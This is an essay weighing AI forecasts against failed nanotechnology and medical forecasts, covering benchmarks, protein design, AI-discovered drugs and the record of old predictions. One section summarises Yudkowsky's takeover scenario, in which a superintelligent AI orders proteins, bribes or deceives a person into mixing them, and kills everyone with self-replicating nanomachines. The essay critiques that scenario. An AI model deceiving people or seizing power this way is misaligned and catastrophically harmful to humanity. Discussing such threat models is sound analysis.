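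In software, an engineer can usually see within minutes whether a program gives the right answer, but may take years to find out whether it is secure and easy to change. Newer tests are meant to cover more of these qualities. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%, far below the 80% that models had reached on the older tests. The tasks are different, and greater difficulty may explain part of the gap, but a gap is also what you would expect if passing tests is easier than writing code that people want to keep.

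Progress may also be slower by this standard. In METR's study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept grew about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR calls this evidence weak, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

Success in running a business takes the longest to check. A company's profit also depends on its rivals, its prices and the state of the economy, and nobody can rerun the same year without AI. Some real gains may not show up in profit, because if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. McKinsey's flat 37% is the share reporting that AI had contributed to profit, so it could hide larger gains at the same companies. But there is little sign of that, since the share reporting both a significant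 impact and at least 5% of profit from AI also stayed flat, at about 6%.

The survey shows that people in business had expected faster change. In 2025, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half as many reported in 2026 that it had. The survey closed on 8 June 2026, the day before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so it can't show how the newest models are affecting companies.

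The survey's clearest sign of changed behaviour is that almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with AI. A company can try out such a program within days, long before it knows whether AI has raised its profits.

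## Can AI deliver the nanotechnology and medicine that were promised earlier?

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI to arrive at around the same time and to speed up one another's development. Many AI forecasters now expect AI to come first and then quickly invent the molecular machines and cures that people failed to produce on schedule. AI has already removed one old obstacle, the difficulty of designing proteins. But it hasn't yet produced a molecular assembler or an approved drug, and much of the time needed to develop a medicine is taken up by waiting to see what happens to patients.

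### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It could work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei predicts that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

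He doesn't expect it to happen overnight. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks extra intelligence will often be wasted in the same way. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
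3. **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
4. **People.** Researchers have to obey laws and avoid harming patients, and the public may be slow to change its habits.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that these account for more than half of all progress. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks that researchers could have made many of them years earlier, and that most don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

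The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Scientists who make one big discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make another. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. He writes that people had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that they could use it. A large part of that delay came from missing data, the second item on his list. Biologists noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987 but didn't know what it was for. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which they could do only because databases by then held enough viral sequences. Gene editing followed about eight years later.

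His company also sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing this. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when AI of the kind he describes exists, which he thought might happen as early as 2026. Current models can prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which is part of his definition, but they still do badly at open-ended research.

### How AI learned to design proteins

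Amodei's best example of what AI can do for biology is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers had worked on this problem for about fifty years, often by trying to calculate the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, instead learned from protein structures that experimenters had measured and put in a public database, which held about 170,000 of them by then.

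AlphaFold also compares versions of the same protein from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one spoils the fit unless the other changes too. For many proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as a laboratory measurement that could take months.

A designer must do the opposite and find a sequence that will fold into a useful shape. In 2023 David Baker's group, which had been designing proteins for two decades, published a program called RFdiffusion. The researchers took known structures, scrambled them a little at a time, and trained a network to undo the scrambling. When the network starts from a completely random arrangement, it produces the structure of a new protein. A second network chooses a sequence for this structure, and AlphaFold predicts whether the sequence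 will fold as intended. When Baker's group designed proteins to stick to particular targets, about 19% of them did, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that this opens the route he proposed in 1981, from designed proteins to stiffer machines and eventually to factories. He seems to be right about the first step. But binding to a target is about the simplest job a protein can do. A machine part that picks up a reactive molecule, moves it and releases it has to change shape in a controlled way, and networks have far fewer measured examples of that to learn from. Drexler says the remaining chain of developments is long, and he expects design to be the bottleneck throughout.

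### What if the design was wrong?

Richard Jones, the physicist who set out six challenges for molecular manufacturing, is less sure that design is the bottleneck. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he considers three explanations for the slow progress. Established scientists may have blocked the work, the engineering may have been harder than the theorists thought, or Drexler may have drawn the wrong lesson from living cells, which rely on soft materials and random jostling. If opposition from scientists was the only problem, Jones thinks an advanced AI might plausibly develop the technology quickly. If the basic idea was wrong, he writes, "it's not clear that AI will help".

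CBN's experiments in 2026 favour the second explanation. Its researchers repeatedly put pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them, so positioning molecules mechanically can work, at least in a vacuum near absolute zero. But this took the company about 17 years. AI could help with work like this by suggesting new tool molecules and running the microscope day and night. It would still have to run the experiments, since CBN's calculations of bond strength hadn't shown how reliably the tool would work.

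The experiments don't resolve Jones's doubts about Kurzweil's robots in the bloodstream, which would have to work somewhere warm and wet. However, an AI wouldn't have to use Drexler's designs. If soft machines work better in the body, a capable AI could design those instead, and AI-designed proteins are already a start. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of diamond robots in our capillaries, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will find another way to do the same job.

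### Proteins in a beaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a teenager expected nanotechnology by 2015, now uses it to explain how AI could kill everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes an AI far more intelligent than people that has got access to the internet. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The attack goes like this:

1. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that will make the matching proteins and post them to a customer.
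2. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple nanofactory, which builds more advanced machines.
4. These machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria", copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

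Yudkowsky says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2. Those critics were wrong about how hard the problem was. But AlphaFold relied on decades of laboratory measurements, and there are no comparable measurements of working nanofactories for an AI to learn from.

The third step is the hardest to believe. It goes directly from soft proteins in water to diamond-like machinery, while Drexler expects several generations of materials and devices in between. The AI also has to get everything right without testing it. If the nanofactory needed 20 new parts and each had a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that all 20 would work is only about 12%. The AI could pay people to run tests, but that would take longer and give someone a chance to notice.

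Yudkowsky would answer that something much smarter than us could be right far more than 90% of the time, or could think of a better plan. Nanotechnology is his concrete example of a more general claim, that a sufficiently intelligent system could find some way to become powerful without human help. So you can reject the beaker scenario and still worry about AI. You would need another example, though, and he chose nanotechnology because there are detailed studies of what it could do.

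### AI's drugs in human trials

Medicine offers more evidence, because companies have been testing AI-developed drugs in people for several years. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I tests the drug's safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). These are three of the most advanced candidates, with details from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November:

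| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Stage | Next news expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | Under review in the US and Europe | US decision in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase III | October 2029 |

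Zasocitinib looks like a very good psoriasis drug. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for an existing pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations and targeted a protein researchers already knew. The head of research at Nimbus, which found the drug, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

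Rentosertib is a better test, because AI identified a protein that nobody had linked to the disease and designed the molecule that blocks it. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. These results are encouraging, but results from such a small trial can easily be misleading.

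Other drug candidates have failed. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The company Schrödinger stopped testing a drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports.

Drug candidates often fail, so the success rate matters more than any single failure. A 2024 analysis from Boston Consulting Group, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I but only about 40% in Phase II. The usual rates are about 50% and 40%, according to ProMarket. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, found a similar pattern among small companies. Their AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years and did about as well as other programmes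 in Phase II. Too few have finished Phase III to estimate a success rate.

The samples are small. Boston Consulting Group studied about two dozen molecules in total, and fewer had reached Phase II. If four drugs out of ten succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The Phase I advantage also depends on the comparison. IQVIA's 75% is close to the FDA's figure of about 70% for drugs in general, although IQVIA did find a substantial advantage over similar companies that weren't using AI.

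AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which helps in Phase I trials. But most drugs fail in Phase II because blocking the chosen protein doesn't do much for the disease, and AI hasn't yet been shown to choose better proteins than people do.

### The slowest step

Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, argued in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that AI had made most progress in parts of drug research that weren't holding it up, such as chemistry. The slow and expensive part is finding out which treatments work in people, because laboratory and animal tests for the remaining diseases don't reliably predict this. An AI trained on data from those tests will learn to predict their results rather than how patients will respond.

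He also blamed incentives. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it builds a better laboratory model of a disease and finds a promising target with it, competitors can pursue that target as soon as early trials succeed. So companies spend too much on molecules and too little on models. In 2018 they had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

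Amodei answers part of this by imagining AI that does the biologist's whole job, including inventing better cell and animal models, rather than only analysing existing data. He and Scannell therefore agree about what would help most. Scannell's chapter also predates AI agents that could do much research. But his point about incentives still applies, because a better cell or animal model would be cheaper to build with AI but just as hard to profit from.

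The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* gives an investor's reply. Its author invests in young biotechnology companies, including some that use AI, so he profits if others share his optimism. He concedes that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law. Laboratory work before the first trial makes up only about 7% of what companies spend on a drug. But small companies usually sell a drug after Phase II, when laboratory work makes up about 30% of the spending so far. Cheaper discovery could therefore greatly benefit them and their investors.

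It would do less for the cost of new medicines. Suppose a company spends $12 million per candidate on laboratory work, $7 million on Phase I, $20 million on Phase II and $90 million on Phase III. The first and last figures are close to US government estimates that the investor quotes, and the other two are my rough split of what remains. If AI raises the success rate in Phase I from 50% to 85%, 70% more candidates reach the market, but the cost of each approved drug falls by only about 17%, because the extra candidates go on to expensive trials where most fail. If the same improvement came in Phase II, the cost would fall by about 25%.

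People who work on trials tend to think trials are the first thing to improve. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, which uses AI to speed them up. He recalls offering a promising drug to a large company, which told him it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. The co-founder of Regeneron says testing a drug cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost $500,000.

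### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. This looked like one of the discoveries Amodei had in mind. The agents searched for a combined total of about 20,000 hours, which is about as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it doesn't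 train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right from what either has published. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people pointed the agents in the right direction and the agents searched quickly, which is useful but isn't what Amodei predicted. If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, which happens often in science.

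As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Biologists likewise didn't know what CRISPR did in 1987. The search took less than a day, but finding out whether the enzymes are useful will take laboratory work.

### Robots at the bench

Automated laboratories could speed up that kind of work. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein. The model chose mixtures for the robots to test, then used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost by 40%. Both companies were promoting their own products, and they tested only one protein. They also chose a process that uses the contents of broken-up cells, so the robots didn't have to wait for anything to grow.

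In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it hadn't made any new materials. The software had misread some of the results, and several of the "new" compounds were already known. The robots mixed and heated powders quickly, but the laboratory didn't check the products well enough.

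### What still takes time

AI could shorten only part of rentosertib's Phase III trial. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the main results are due in October 2029, 37 months later. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 12 months. Most of the other 25 months will be spent finding about 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics. AI might find them much faster, but it can't shorten the 12 months of treatment.

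The same is true of the other steps:

| Step | Usual time | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule | Months to years | Nearly all of it | Making the molecule and testing it |
| Experiments on cells | Days to weeks each | The number of experiments, by choosing them better | Growing the cells |
| Experiments on animals | Months each | Some of them, if better cell tests can replace them | Waiting for the disease to develop |
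| Human trials | About 2 to 7 years | Finding patients and analysing results | Following the patients |
| Applying for approval | 1 to 1.5 years | Preparing the documents | The regulator's decision |

A drug therefore needs roughly three to eight years after the first person takes it. In Amodei's ten years, companies could test thousands of drugs at the same time, but they would have time for only one to three rounds of learning from one set of patients before designing the next drug.

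Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year. He argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. This is a good argument, because a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients, and regulators approve very effective drugs faster. But a large effect doesn't help much if it takes years to appear. Covid vaccine trials were quick because thousands of people were catching the disease every day. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's could work perfectly and still need years of follow-up, because the people on the placebo take years to fall ill. Amodei accepts this for ageing, where he says scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts but not yet know they had done so.

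Researchers could save time by using an early sign that a treatment works, such as a blood test that predicts who will get dementia. AI may well be good at finding such tests, but researchers would still have to follow patients for years, at least once, to show that a test predicts what happens to them.

In molecular manufacturing, researchers can see within a single microscope session whether a carbon pair went where they wanted it, whereas medical trials may have to wait for participants to fall ill. If AI becomes good at designing tool molecules and running these experiments, it could speed up nanotechnology more than medicine, though nanotechnology has much further to go.

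## How much can failed forecasts about one technology tell us about another?

The failure of similar forecasts about nanotechnology is a weak argument against AI forecasts because it is only one case. Researchers have checked hundreds of other old forecasts, and those that extended a measured trend have generally done better than those that relied on expert opinion. AI forecasters use both methods.

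### What happened to old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations that might arrive by the end of the century. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, about 45% came true. Albright (2002) divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. By 1967 computing and communications equipment was getting steadily cheaper and better, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

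Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts were for at least ten years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team managed to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast with a single date as a success if that date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the date. By this rule, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a Singularity in 2045 would be a success if the Singularity came between 2033 and 2057.

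Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than expert opinion. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that quantitative methods did better. Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to count against the idea that forecasters are always too optimistic. But nobody can measure a forecast's error in years until the event happens, so this finding can't account for forecasts of things that still don't exist, such as assemblers.

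Some groups have forecast technology well. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and other equipment in 2020, and experts rated their average accuracy at 0.76 out of 1. Armed forces plan their purchases decades ahead, which probably makes their equipment easier to forecast.

Arb Research, a consultancy, checked predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. It searched about a third of that non-fiction, and most of the predictions it found were for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Some of the correct predictions were more impressive than others. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and photographs,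 while Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel.

These examples show why a hit rate is hard to interpret. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy complained that old forecasts were often vague and rarely included a confidence level. Researchers also rarely know how well a simple method, such as extending a line on a chart, would have done on the same questions. Mullins reported that every forecasting method beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned her study, didn't find that comparison convincing.

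### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's record is especially relevant because he used one law to predict nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he scored 147 predictions about 2009 that he had made in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", a total of 86%. Others have scored him much lower. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had two groups of volunteers judge 172 predictions from one of his 1990s books. The programmer Dan Luu scored a list of his predictions from Wikipedia.

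| Scorer | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine direct volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Much of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins.

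The score also depends on how you divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two for the passage, even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

Kurzweil has also described his record inconsistently. In 2010 he defended some near misses by pointing out that his predictions were for decades, not specific years. In 2017 he told Fortune that 78% of the same predictions were correct "exactly to the year".

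Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of them, about half of the judgements were "false", the lowest mark available. One failed forecast was that carbon nanotubes would be in common use in computer circuits. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. This is only one reader's impression, but it suggests that we shouldn't discount his AI forecasts as much as his nanotechnology forecasts.

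Luu also scored other well-known futurists, and none got more than 10% of their predictions right. For comparison, Luu scored a few people remembered for accurate predictions, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his software industry predictions right. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. In Luu's view, the poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and didn't study their mistakes.

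### Assemblers or computer chips?

A reference class is the set of past cases against which we judge a new forecast. AI forecasts look hopeless if we group AI with molecular assemblers and fusion power, but sensible if we group it with computer chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing. Supporters of fusion have been promising power stations since the 1950s, while the price of solar panels per watt has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s. AI has something in common with both groups, so skeptics and optimists can each choose the one that supports their view.

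Forecasts of DNA sequencing's price held up, but forecasts of what it would soon do for medicine mostly didn't. So it makes more sense to classify forecasts by what they claim than by technology. A forecast that AI will handle tasks twice as long within a few months extends a measured trend, like a forecast about chips. A forecast that this ability will transform the world by 2035 also depends on things the trend doesn't measure, as forecasts of genomic medicine did. Early AI forecasters relied too much on a measured trend too, and computers got cheaper for decades without producing the promised AI.

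Memory also distorts the choice of examples. Failed forecasts of flying cars and nanobots make good stories, while successful forecasts soon seem obvious. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasts came true, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 30 failures and four successes, and conclude that forecasts fail 88% of the time instead of 60%. Optimists have the opposite bias if they remember Moore's law and forget trends that stopped, such as the rising speed of airliners. Muehlhauser noticed that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, each side lists the examples that suit it.

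One more failure makes little difference to the success rate in a fair list of comparable forecasts. If five of 20 had come true, adding nanotechnology as another failure would lower the rate from 25% to 24%.

The failure matters more if both forecasts relied on the same mistake. Someone who expected AI by 2029 only because of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns should have lost some confidence when the law gave the wrong dates for nanotechnology, but there is much less reason to doubt a forecast based on measurements of what AI can do.

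### Published comparisons

Several writers have compared nanotechnology and AI directly, though mostly not to judge whether AI forecasts will come true. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology had thrived partly because its developers consulted widely, including with activists and others outside the field. They thought AI policy relied too heavily on company executives and technical experts. This may be good advice about governing AI, but it doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive. By "nanotechnology" they mostly mean nanoscale materials and devices, which succeeded. They also rely on only one case, and Maynard helped lead some of the work they praise.

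Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, looked at how promises that attract investment can cause problems later. The US government's nanotechnology programme promised materials with "unique" properties. But the Environmental Protection Agency has only 90 days to assess a new chemical, and it relies partly on data about similar chemicals already on sale. If a material is unique, the agency may have nothing to compare it with. By the same reasoning, if an AI company tells investors its model can replace a doctor, regulators may want the evidence they would expect from a doctor.

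Hype could plausibly delay a product this way, but that can't explain why nobody built an assembler, since no one ever had one to submit to a regulator. Klaessig also compared AI with the other two technologies on seven points, such as how people define them and whether they create new markets. He rated AI as similar to nanotechnology on four and to biotechnology on four, so counting similarities doesn't tell us which one to use as a guide.

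*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* (2026) asks what happens to a field when the public stops believing its grand story. Its author, who studied nanotechnology at university, argues that the field survived for three reasons:

1. The useful science didn't depend on the idea of tiny robots.
2. Companies could stop using the word "nano" and keep selling the products.
3. The US government supplied patient money, up to about $45 billion since 2001.

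The author thinks AI is more exposed on all three counts but says this is not a prediction that AI will fail. The point about money is good, because private investors generally want returns sooner than governments do. The point about names is weaker, because AI researchers already dropped their field's name once, after the collapse of the late 1980s, and carried on with the work. The author also accepts Smalley's argument that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" made Drexler's machines unworkable. CBN's carbon-placement experiments contradict that argument, at least for the basic chemical step.

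The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) listed seven common errors in predictions about AI. One is to assume that exponential growth will continue. It can stop because of a physical limit or because customers have enough, and sometimes the growth was never exponential. In his example, the storage on a $400 Apple iPod music player doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the most storage available on an iPhone that year was 256 gigabytes. By 2007 an iPod could hold most people's music collections, so they had little reason to pay for more.

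Brooks also warned that new technology spreads slowly, since factories keep old equipment for decades. AI's small effect on company profits so far is consistent with this. But knowing the common errors didn't make his own judgement of AI's progress reliable. He called the success of neural networks an "isolated event", three years before researchers published the scaling laws. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. Nine years later, Claude was translating very large programs between programming languages.

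Brooks makes his forecasts easy to check. In 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050, and he began scoring them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*.

### Starting from a base rate

Bayes' rule is a way to combine a reference class with evidence about a particular case. You start with the odds that a forecast of this kind comes true, then multiply them by how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong:

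new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if right / chance of the evidence if wrong)

The figures in this example are invented. If 5% of forecasts that a technology will transform the world within a few decades come true, the starting odds for any one such forecast are 1 to 19.

AI has products that customers pay for. Suppose 90% of technologies that go on to transform the world have such products at this stage, and so do 30% of those that don't. The odds triple. AI also has a measured trend in what it can do. Suppose 80% of the successes have one and 20% of the failures, which multiplies the odds by four:

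(1/19) × 3 × 4 = 12/19

These odds equal a probability of about 39%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a technology can have both customers and a steep trend and still disappoint people, as DNA sequencing did.

Multiplying by both numbers also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. They overlap somewhat, since customers pay for AI partly because it keeps improving. If the trend only doubles the odds after we account for the products, the total factor falls from 12 to 6.

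| Starting rate | After multiplying the odds by 12 | After multiplying the odds by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 39% | 24% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% |
| 40% | 89% | 80% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence could therefore end up at 11% and 75% if they started at 1% and 20%. Nobody knows the right starting rate, because studies of old forecasts mostly counted more ordinary predictions, and there have been too few forecasts of worldwide transformation to give a reliable rate.

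In 2005 assemblers had neither products nor a trend of their own. Using the same figures, there is a 10% chance of seeing no products if the forecast is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. There is a 20% chance of seeing no trend if the forecast is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Together, these would lower a starting probability of 5% to about 0.2%. That is probably too low, because even very successful technologies have no products in their early years.

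It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone might start at 40% because they group AI with chips and solar panels, which had paying customers and steady trends. They should then stay at 40% rather than move up to 89%, because they already used those facts to choose the starting rate.
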